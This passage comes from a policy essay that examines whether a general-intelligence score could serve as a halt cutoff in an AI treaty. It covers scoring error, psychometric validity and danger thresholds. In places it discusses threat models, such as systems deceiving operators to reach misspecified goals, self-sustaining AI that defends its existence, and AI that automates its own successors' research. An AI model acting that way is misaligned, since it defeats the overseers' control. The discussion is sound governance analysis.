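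If a system's true score is exactly at the cutoff of 90, each tester has a 50% chance of finding that it meets the cutoff, whatever the standard error, and two testers disagree half the time. If the true score is 93 and the standard error is 3, the true score is one standard error above the cutoff. Each tester then has an 84% chance of finding that the system meets it, and they disagree about 27% of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16).

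| True score | Chance of disagreement if the standard error is 1 | If it is 3 | If it is 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 91 | 27% | 47% | 49% |
| 93 | 0.3% | 27% | 44% |
| 96 | Almost none | 4% | 29% |

The same figures apply below the cutoff. If the standard error is 3, two honest testers will reach opposite verdicts 27% of the time about a system whose true score is 87, and at least that often about any system whose true score is within 3 points of the cutoff.

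The two testers' scores will often differ by several points. If the standard error is 3 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and will exceed 8 points about one time in 20. To measure the standard error, two teams could each score the same 10 or 20 frozen systems without consulting each other, calculate the standard deviation of the differences, and divide it by √2. The study would need only the two teams' time and the developers' cooperation.

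The calculation leaves out disagreements over method, such as whether to allow saved notes. Testers A and B were measuring two different things, rather than the same true score with random error, so their scores could differ even if each had a standard error of zero.

### Repairs and what they cost

Using fixed questions, a fixed harness and repeated runs would each reduce disagreement between testers. If both testers used the same questions and averaged many runs, they would usually agree on tests with a numerical pass mark. In the example with a standard error of 3, this would remove the variation from the 4-point ability and the two 2-point abilities, assuming all three have numerical pass marks. The variance would fall from 9 to 3, and the standard error to 1.7. The chance that the testers disagree about a system at 93 would fall from 27% to 8%.

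The standard error of an average score falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting a purely random error from 3 points to 1 takes nine full runs. This is practical for a quiz but less so for the memory tests, some of which require a system to go through a week's worth of experiences before it answers. Repetition also doesn't reduce errors caused by a misleading question or a biased grader, which recur in every run.

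Two testers who use the same questions may agree closely on a score that is too high. If the set contains few questions on a subject where the system is weak, both will overestimate the system by about the same amount. Secret questions also need replacing when they leak, and someone has to make sure that each new set is as hard as the last.

A fixed harness makes models easier to compare but can badly underestimate them, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. Testers could run both a standard harness and the developer's best one and use the higher score. That would roughly double the work and require developers to hand over their best harness, which they would have little reason to do if a high score meant they had to stop.

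Better marking instructions and double grading would make scores on the judged abilities more consistent. If they removed all the variation from the 12 small abilities in the example and nothing else changed, the standard error would fall from 3 to 2.4, and the chance of disagreement at a score of 93 would fall to about 20%. If strictness were the main problem, the standard error would fall much more, from 6.5 to 2.4. The main drawbacks are the expert time required and the loss of some of the flexibility that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted, since graders could no longer switch to a better test when one appeared.

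When testers disagree, they need enough detail to find out why. Reynolds recommends keeping the result for each question, the prompts and tool settings, the repeated answers, the scorers' decisions and the exact version of the model. If testers had only two totals, 84 and 91, they would know that something went wrong but not what. With the full records, they could see that the 7-point difference came from saved notes and argue about that. Reynolds accepts that some of this material is too sensitive to publish and suggests secure facilities or independent auditors, though rival governments would first have to agree on the auditors.

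None of these repairs helps with a system whose true score is exactly at the cutoff, because testers will still disagree half the time. Reynolds' law firm avoids a similar problem by allowing a third verdict. The firm requires that fewer than 3% of the assistant's memos have serious defects after review. In one condition it finds two defective memos out of 200, but the true rate could be as high as 3.11%, so it records the result as unresolved and can collect more cases.

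A treaty could do the same by treating scores between 85 and 95 as unresolved. For a system with a true score of 90 and a standard error of 3, the chance that one tester reports "met" and the other "not met" would fall from 50% to about 0.5%. But each tester would report "unresolved" about nine times in ten, and the parties would still have to agree on whether development could continue while the result was unresolved.

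## Whether human test scores mean the same thing for machines

An AGI Score could mislead testers even if those in every country always gave a system the same score. Reading aloud fluently is a good sign that a schoolchild understands the text. Text-to-speech software would get the same high mark for fluency every time, but it understands nothing. The fluency test is reliable for both, but it doesn't measure comprehension when the software takes it.

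The AGI Score applies tests developed for people to machines, so it depends on a chain of four claims:

1. CHC theory correctly describes the abilities on which people differ.
2. Psychologists' tests measure those abilities in people.
3. The same tests measure the same abilities in AI systems.
4. The total therefore reflects how generally intelligent a system is.

Psychologists still disagree about parts of the theory, and the evidence about machines is much newer and thinner.

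### What correlations among human tests show

Ilić and Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) that people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The general factor, g, summarises this pattern and accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. David Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that versions of g from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and that g predicts job performance, education and health.

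None of this proves that g is a single thing in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, such as an unusually efficient nervous system. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the summary can exist without the cause. Suppose there are 100 unrelated elementary skills, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no general ability exists.

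The founders of CHC theory disagreed about g. Carroll put it at the top of his model, while Horn did not accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the best-validated model of human intelligence, but refer readers to two critical reviews from 2019. One, Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC*, compiles challenges to the theory, including that it explains little, makes no testable predictions and is too closely tied to one set of tests, the Woodcock-Johnson. The other, by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, covers empirical problems and their consequences for clinical practice and policy.

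Psychologists also dispute whether some of the broad abilities are separate. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and writing ability correlated at 0.91 with specialised knowledge. The AGI Score treats reading and general knowledge as separate domains, so it counts one ability twice if the two are nearly the same.

Even if psychologists agreed on a list of abilities, the list could be incomplete, because factor analysis can find an ability only if people differ in it. If all adults could do something equally well, a test of it would not correlate with anything, and the ability would never enter the theory, even though a machine might lack it. Intelligence tests also take a few hours at most, so they are weak evidence of the ability to keep a project going for a week. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by testing memory over longer periods.

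### Digit span in a person and in a language model

To compare people with machines, a test needs measurement invariance, meaning that a given score has to mean the same thing in both populations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between populations are not valid without it. The usual way to define it starts from a simple model of a test score:

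score = a + b × ability + error

Here a is the score of someone of average ability, and b is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Strong measurement invariance requires a, b and the typical size of the error to be the same in both populations. A weaker version requires only b to be the same.

Digit span is a standard test of working memory in which a person repeats a series of digits read aloud by the tester. Suppose the average adult can repeat 7 digits, and each standard deviation of working-memory ability adds 2. A person who repeats 11 is then about two standard deviations above average, and we would expect them to be good at other tasks that require holding things in mind, such as mental arithmetic.

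A language model receives the digits as text, which stays in its context window (the text it can use at one time) while it answers. It can therefore copy them, as a person could copy a list on the desk. If it copies 1,007 digits correctly, the human formula puts its working memory 500 standard deviations above average. That result is absurd because the formula's values for a and b come from people. For the model, b could be close to zero if even a weak model can copy a long list.

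Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 both points for working memory with text, the same as GPT-5. But they attributed its lower marks for reading and writing partly to its "imprecise working memory", which made it worse at reading long documents and proofreading. The working memory tests, which use short lists, had missed this weakness. The total score did reflect some of the difference between the two models, but under reading and writing.

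Researchers can check for measurement invariance by giving the same tests to many people and many models, estimating a and b for each population, and comparing the estimates. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* shows a personality test failing this check. This could be because the test is flawed or because personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all. Nobody appears to have run this check on the full set of tests behind the AGI Score.

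It would be hard to validate a human test well on language models, because it is unclear what a representative sample of models is. A hundred models may be slightly altered copies of a few originals, unlike a hundred people, who are separate individuals. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers don't agree on whether to treat one model as an individual or as a population, since it can answer as many different characters.

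### A common factor in 591 models

It is easier to test whether abilities rise together in machines as they do in people. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the test results of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed models too similar to others, which left 591. They chose 12 tests, three for each of four CHC abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

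All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac also expected to find the four CHC abilities beneath the general factor, but the statistical model that included them gave negative values for some variances, which is impossible. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

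The correlations between individual tests help explain why. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a reasoning test. Scores on it correlated at 0.95 with scores on Winogrande, a reading test, but at only 0.45 with scores on a set of elementary mathematics problems that they also classed as reasoning. In these models, tests of the same ability under CHC theory could correlate less strongly than tests of different abilities.

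This is weak evidence against using CHC for machines. Ilić and Gignac admit that their reasoning tests were not very good, and the website had no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed. Knowledge and reading are also hard to separate in people.

The strong general factor is also weak evidence of general intelligence. Among children aged 3 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models trained on more text tend to do better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise acquired from training material.

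The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers choose. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one.

### How the common factor has changed

Krakauer studied whether the common factor is stable over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his analyses use a smaller set. Among the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance.

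Part of this reflects progress, since later models were better than early ones across the benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the share fell to 77%. Models that scored above the average for their time on one benchmark therefore still tended to do so on the others.

He also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period with four benchmarks.

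| Period | Models | Variance due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the latest fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that AI systems are becoming more specialised as they improve, but calls the results preliminary.

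The 64% figure deserves little weight. With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would produce a first factor of about 60% on average by chance. When Krakauer added models to the sample one by one instead of separating them by period, the factor never fell below 90%. The benchmarks may also have caused some of the decline. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so the test correlates less with others even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

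Krakauer's most relevant result for the AGI Score may be how the benchmarks group once he removes the common factor. Removing it makes the remaining correlations negative on average for arithmetical reasons, so the positive ones are the most informative. School word problems correlated with writing code (0.53), and competition mathematics correlated with PhD-level science questions (0.59). The AGI Score, however, puts word problems and competition mathematics in the same domain, as a human school would.

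These groups may not last either. The correlation between competition mathematics and science scores fell from 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among those released over the next six months, although each period included only a handful of models. Developers can change how they build and train models within months, so a test shown to work for one generation of models might not work for the next.

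### Questionnaires that ranked models wrongly

A test can behave much the same in a machine as in people and still give a false picture of the machine. Jung and colleagues gave 17 language models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values, then compared each model's answers with its behaviour in a related practical task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women; for racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to an American city; and for moral values, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

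The questionnaires passed several of the usual checks. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people. The scores were also related as psychological theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. The questionnaires did badly on one check, in which the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. One model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

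But the scores did not predict what the models did. For sexism and racism, the models that scored as least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the practical task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled women's reference letters with words like "warm" and "generous", stereotyped praise that can count against women in hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about prejudice may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

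Reynolds cites this study as a warning about ranking AI systems with human tests, but the warning applies only partly to tests of ability. A model can reject a sexist statement because its developers trained it to, whereas solving an equation requires some way of finding the answer. Jung and colleagues also used only one practical task for each trait. Still, the study shows that human-like correlations between tests are not enough to establish that the tests work, so researchers also need to compare scores with performance outside the test.

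Evidence from ability tests is mixed. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a study in which language models reached top human levels in verbal comprehension on the Wechsler scale, a widely used IQ test. In other studies, models matched or beat people on puzzles like Raven's matrices, but often failed when researchers slightly changed the puzzles or moved them to an unfamiliar setting. People handled these changes much better, so a high score was a worse guide to reasoning in models than in people. These studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably cope better with such changes, since GPT-6 Astra solved a set of unfamiliar games almost perfectly when it had a suitable harness.

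### Whether a checklist avoids the problem

A human test could fail for one ability in a language model and work well for another, so the evidence so far doesn't support rejecting human tests altogether, as some critics do. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), for example, asks whether applying a theory of biological minds to language models is a category error.

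Hendrycks and colleagues could also reply that their score doesn't depend on g or the human correlations. A driving examiner checks parking, signalling and emergency stops because drivers need all three, whether or not people who park well also signal well. The AGI Score can serve as a checklist of things an educated adult can do.

This defence works best for tests of skills that people value for their own sake. A system that transcribes speech with few errors can transcribe speech, however it does so, and the 4 points it gets for this don't depend on any theory of the human mind.

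The defence is weaker when a test matters mainly as a sign of something broader. Hardly anyone needs to complete Raven's matrices at work, but psychologists use them because people who do well on them tend to reason well about other things. The matrices are also worth 4 points, but a system that earns those points has shown only that it can solve the puzzles, unless there is evidence that machines that solve them also reason well about other things. The same applies to the point for sorting cards by a hidden rule. Most of the 100 points probably fall in between. Answering questions about a long document, for instance, is useful in itself and also a sign of wider understanding.

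Reynolds identifies four ways to use CHC theory in testing for AGI: to choose a varied set of tasks, to summarise how scores vary together, to interpret scores as real capacities, and to make predictions or decisions. Each use needs its own evidence. The checklist defence justifies using CHC to choose tasks. Calling the total score a measure of general intelligence is an interpretation, and stopping AI development because of that score is a decision, so both need evidence beyond the checklist defence.

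Adding more domains may not provide that evidence. Reynolds gives the example of a system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning. It may be generally capable, or it may only be good at short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. Both explanations fit the scores, and would still fit if the system passed a similar test in medicine. Testers would have to change the conditions to tell them apart, for example by making the tasks much longer or having the system use unfamiliar tools.

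Adding up scores from different tests also assumes that a point on one is worth about as much as a point on another. Scoring every domain from 0 to 10 does not make a 1-point gain in hearing equal to a 1-point gain in mathematics.

### Measuring difficulty without human norms

Another approach is to design tests for machines from the start. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, presents a new version of the C-test, which he helped develop in the 1990s. In each problem, the test-taker has to continue a sequence. One sequence begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean, so the next country is Albania.

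The test measures the difficulty of a problem in bits, without asking how many people can solve it. A fixed language model, called the reference machine, supplies the measurements for this formula:

difficulty = c + log₂ t

The first term, c, is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. It depends on how likely the reference machine is to produce that description after seeing the start of the sequence. If the probability is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, c is 30 bits. The second term depends on t, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the machine processes to work out the continuation from the rule. If t is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, the second term adds 10 bits, making the total difficulty 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work that a systematic search for the answer could take.

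The test also excludes ambiguous problems. The sequence "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so neither answer is clearly right.

Because the test-maker starts with a rule and generates the sequence from it, a fairly weak model can help to create problems that stronger models can't solve. Hernández-Orallo used a reference machine with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and gave the resulting test to 12 models. Success rates fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Even for the strongest model, the method could still check harder problems across a range of about 190 bits. A test based on human percentiles, by contrast, can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform every human.

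The C-test avoids much of the objection to human tests, because it needs no human sample and does not assume that abilities are related in machines as they are in people. The test is still influenced by people, because its reference machine learned from human writing. Hernández-Orallo intends this, so that problems can draw on shared knowledge such as geography. A problem's difficulty, measured in bits, also depends on the choice of reference machine, and it could fall if someone later finds a rule that takes fewer bits.

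The bigger gap is between continuing sequences and being generally intelligent. A system could excel at finding patterns yet have no long-term memory. As with Raven's matrices, the question is therefore whether systems that do well on the C-test also do well elsewhere. Hernández-Orallo reports a correlation of 0.76 between the models' C-test results and an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. That is encouraging, but with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

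Hernández-Orallo and other researchers have also developed scales that cover more abilities. They rate how much each question demands of each ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, and then find the level of demand at which a system starts to fail. People choose the abilities and write the rating rules, so the scales may carry over human assumptions. However, researchers can test the scales without comparing the system with a person, by using its resulting profile to predict which new questions it will answer correctly. If the predictions are often wrong, the scales do not work for that system.

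## Whether a general-intelligence cutoff tracks danger

Governments would sign a halt treaty to prevent harm, so the cutoff has to predict danger, not just how well a system will answer new questions. The argument for using a general-intelligence scale has three steps:

1. The worst risks come from AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of abilities.
2. Testers can grade how strong and how broad a system's abilities are.
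3. Therefore, a grade can mark the point where development should stop.

Even if testers solved their scoring problems and made step 2 true, the conclusion would follow only if danger began at roughly the same grade in every system. A system with a low grade could cause a catastrophe, and one with a high grade could be harmless, even if the very worst risks come only from broadly capable systems.

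### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physics professor Aguirre (2025) gives the best reason to believe step 1. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without much oversight), generality (handling many kinds of task and learning new ones) and intelligence (performing at expert level). When he wrote, only humans had all three.

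A system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence leaves people some control. A chess program may beat everyone, but it only plays chess. A system that only answers questions may know more than any expert, but a person has to act on the answers. A system with all three could run a company or a criminal gang by itself, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could predict or control it once it surpassed human abilities.

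He proposes rules that get stricter as the properties combine. In the table, "safety case" means a documented argument that a system is safe.

| Tier | System | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Possibly a safety case before release |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before release |
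| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval before training; guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch before release |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the limit |

Only computing power triggers the outright ban. Aguirre wants definitions of prohibited work to be as crisp as possible, and he thinks people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived under any existing definition. So although he argues that general systems should be feared, he doesn't propose a cutoff on a general-intelligence scale.

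Neither scale matches his danger zone well. His "full" AGI does essentially all cognitive work at the level of top experts, which no single person can do. That is close to Exceptional or Superhuman in the Levels of AGI, but far above the well-educated adult at the top of the AGI Score. The Levels of AGI put autonomy on a separate scale, and the AGI Score leaves it out. Aguilera Briones adds that the AGI Score's definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

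A defender could reply that autonomy needs no separate test because developers can easily add it. Aguirre similarly warns that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous, and he counts a system as strongly autonomous if people could easily make it so. This reply is strongest near the top of the scale, where a system is capable enough to act alone once someone lets it.

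### Risks at each level of AGI

Morris and colleagues attach different risks to different levels. Below Expert AGI, and for narrow systems at any level, they expect harm mainly from people misusing AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. They think existential risk is most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal.

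If "Levels of AGI" is right, a halt at Competent AGI would come two levels before the worst risks, which is a useful margin when one new model can be much stronger than the last. But the paper bases its deception example on thought experiments and says that a more complete analysis of the risks at each level has yet to be done.

Their division also makes the lower levels look safer than they may be, since misuse can be catastrophic too. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires skills matters. For example, it might become good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Two systems at the same level could have acquired their skills in different orders, and only one of them might be dangerous.

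### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a dangerous level. Their May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, distinguishes capability (how well a system solves the tasks it is given) from power (how much it can change its surroundings). A system may know how to empty a bank account, but it can't do so unless someone gives it access or it breaks in. They conclude that people can keep control at any level of capability by limiting what systems may do. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI under oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

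Aguirre expects the opposite. He argues that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted to steal or leak it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments can regulate how people use AI instead of halting development, but if Aguirre is right, restrictions on use will eventually fail, so governments have to limit what developers build.

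### Dangerous systems that could come before AGI

Even if Aguirre is right, the order in which dangers arrive is a problem for a cutoff. Hendrycks and colleagues define six other types of strategically important AI, which they say could arrive before or after AGI. They don't predict an order, so the timings in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Type | What it can do | Possible timing relative to an AGI Score of 100% |
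|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Earlier if specialised knowledge is enough; perhaps later if laboratory work is the main obstacle |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks | Probably earlier, since many of the ten domains are irrelevant to it |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | Unclear; it probably needs long-term memory but not every other ability |
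| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people, producing much more advanced systems | Possibly earlier, since it needs neither hearing nor speech |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually every domain | At about the same time or later |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, including physical work | Probably later |

A cutoff at 100% could protect people only from the types that come after AI reaches that score. Lowering the cutoff would cover more of them, but nobody knows how far to lower it, because none of these types has been tied to a particular score.

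Pandemic AI shows that a system's general intelligence is only loosely connected to its danger. A system can earn full marks for science on the AGI Score without passing biology. Aguirre concedes that general capability is a poor guide here, and says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### An AI researcher that scores 77%

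Suppose a system can do everything involved in AI research, from choosing experiments to training the next model, but can't hear or speak and scores zero on long-term memory storage. It would count as Recursive AI, but it could score at most 77%, because it would lose 13 points for hearing and speech and 10 for memory storage. If it also handled only text, it would lose 17 more points on tests that use images. Its maximum would then be 60%, three points above GPT-5's 57%.

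Such a system might not be possible, because research projects last for months and workarounds for a missing long-term memory may break down over that time. But an AI system could keep detailed logs of its experiments, as human scientists do in notebooks. The memory tests ban external tools, so if testers count the logs as a tool, a system could fail every memory test and still resume last week's work. It is unclear whether logs would be enough for all of AI research, though the research plainly doesn't require hearing.

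A halt at 80% could come too late in this case. The system might design a successor with hearing and long-term memory, and that successor might score 100%. The first system to score above the cutoff would then be one that people had no part in building.

Critics and supporters of the AGI concept agree that governments should watch for automated AI research separately. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up research without limit, but they want early warning in case they are wrong. They point out that definitions of AGI don't capture AI's ability to speed up research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. It suggests that governments revise their plans if AI substantially automates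 more than half of that research. The companies doing the research are best placed to measure this share, but they may be reluctant to disclose it to regulators and competitors.

### One educated adult, or a million

A system that scores 100% matches one highly proficient adult on the tests. The world already has hundreds of millions of well-educated adults, and adding one more rarely threatens civilisation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes two better danger thresholds, one where the risk becomes unacceptable and the other where a system's ability surpasses what people with harmful aims already have. A terrorist group with several trained biologists would gain little biological expertise from a system that knew only what one well-educated adult knows.

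Aguirre notes that an AI system doesn't tire, runs faster on more computing power, and can be copied along with everything it has learned. If a system had an AGI Score of 100%, a company with enough chips to run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed would have the labour of a million educated adults. The score would be the same if the company ran only one copy.

An AI system's obedience also affects how dangerous it is. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to help. Aguirre worries that AI could combine that skill with loyalty to whoever is using it. The danger from a system at 100% therefore depends on factors the score doesn't measure, namely how many copies people run, how fast they run and which requests they refuse.

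### Crossing the cutoff with added parts

A developer can also raise a system's score without changing its main model much. Suppose a treaty sets the cutoff at 90% and a system scores 82%, with 4 of 10 points for auditory processing and none for memory storage.

| Change | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | | 82% |
| Add a better speech module | 5 points | 87% |
| Add a memory module | 6 points | 93% |

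The treaty would now require a halt, although the system's knowledge of viruses and hacking has not increased. If the developer removed the speech module, the score would fall to 88% and the system would be back under the cutoff.

The memory module is more worrying than the speech module. Natural speech might help a criminal commit fraud by phone, but it would do little for AI research. A memory module could let the system pursue a project for weeks and learn from its mistakes. If the module worked by adjusting the model's weights, the system could also change after testing ended. The memory module alone might justify a halt, but in this example it would bring the total only to 88%, so the halt would depend on whether the speech module was added too.

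### Mathematics and hacking in 2026

The AGI Score can't register some of the most striking AI progress of 2026. In November, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). GPT-5 had already earned all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so no advance beyond that standard can raise the total. The proof itself isn't dangerous, but a government that relied on the score would have missed a very large gain in research ability.

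Hacking isn't among the ten domains. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model up to then, and gave access only to a few major technology companies (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

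General capability seems to have risen more smoothly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the model did not break the overall trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that AI's hacking ability had crossed a frightening threshold. If he and Epoch AI are both right, a general measure would have shown fairly ordinary progress while a dangerous ability rose sharply.

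The jump's practical importance is less certain. Epoch AI found a clear gain in exploiting known software flaws but not necessarily in finding new ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so some of the rise may reflect extra searching. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

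Anthropic's decision partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows that a company can hold back a capable model. It also shows that a developer can act on a specific danger without grading the model's general intelligence. Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for Mythos Preview.

### A general score as an early warning

Tests for specific dangers also have weaknesses, since they cover only the dangers someone thought to test for and quickly go out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to challenge models for years last only months. Epoch AI found that scores on some of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were so close to the maximum that they may have hidden the gap between the two models.

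Forecasts based on these tests go out of date too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

A general score could serve as an early warning alongside these tests, even if it could not identify the specific danger. If a new model scored 15 points higher than its predecessor, governments could rerun every danger test and look for abilities that nobody had tested before. A false alarm would lead to some weeks of extra testing, which is much easier to accept than an unnecessary halt.

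Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect AI to bring a sudden change name the specific milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research, instead of talking about AGI. A general score might rise too little to trigger new tests if a model improved mainly at hacking.

Adding danger tests to the general score would only partly help. Morris and colleagues lean towards including abilities like deception and advanced biochemistry in an AGI benchmark, tested in isolated environments. They acknowledge that malicious developers could use a public version of the benchmark to train for those abilities. And if advanced biochemistry were one task in 100, mastering it would raise the total by only one point, so testers would have to report the result separately for anyone to notice.

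### Evidence that a score predicts danger

Researchers could check whether a general score works as a warning by adapting a method from *Safetywashing* (2024), which was designed to test whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. The method combines models' results on ability tests into one capability score, then calculates how closely the models' ranking on that score matches their ranking on each safety benchmark. Researchers could compare rankings on the AGI Score with rankings on tests of hacking, pathogen design and AI research in the same way.

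A strong correlation between AGI Scores and hacking ability would not be enough to show that the score tracks danger, because both could simply be rising over time. Researchers would have to compare models released at about the same time and show that the score predicts danger better than training compute does. If compute predicts it equally well, a treaty should use compute instead, because officials can check it earlier.

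Ability tests may also be a poor guide to how a system tends to behave. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 among 21 models between general capability and results on misalignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers don't want. The correlation was 0.07 among 19 newer models and −0.16 among all 40, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be close to −0.45. Who built a model mattered more than its general capability. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in rankings on one type of safety test and more than half on another.

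For a treaty, the most useful evidence would be the score at which each danger first appears. Suppose three companies' models become able to shut down a power grid at AGI Scores of 78, 80 and 82. A cutoff at 70 would give some warning in every case. If the scores were instead 60, 80 and 100, the average would be the same, but a cutoff at 70 would be too late for the first company and 30 points too early for the last.

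## Cutoffs with binding force in nuclear testing, courts and an AI contract

Governments, courts and companies have attached serious consequences to measurements they knew to be uncertain. A 1974 treaty limited the size of American and Soviet nuclear tests, although neither country could measure the other's explosions exactly. In the United States, a few points on an IQ test can affect whether a state may execute a prisoner. For several years, important terms of the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived.

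### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT). According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but in 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime. They had no agreed way to check compliance for about 14 years, until they settled on new verification rules in June 1990. The treaty entered into force on December 11 of that year.

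*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House document from 1976, notes that each country had conducted many tests above the 150-kiloton limit in the previous decade. The limit was a negotiated number, not the point where weapons became dangerous. It stopped tests of the largest weapons and let smaller ones continue.

Each country estimated the other's yields mainly from seismic waves, which travel through the ground and reach instruments thousands of kilometres away. The relationship is roughly

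magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

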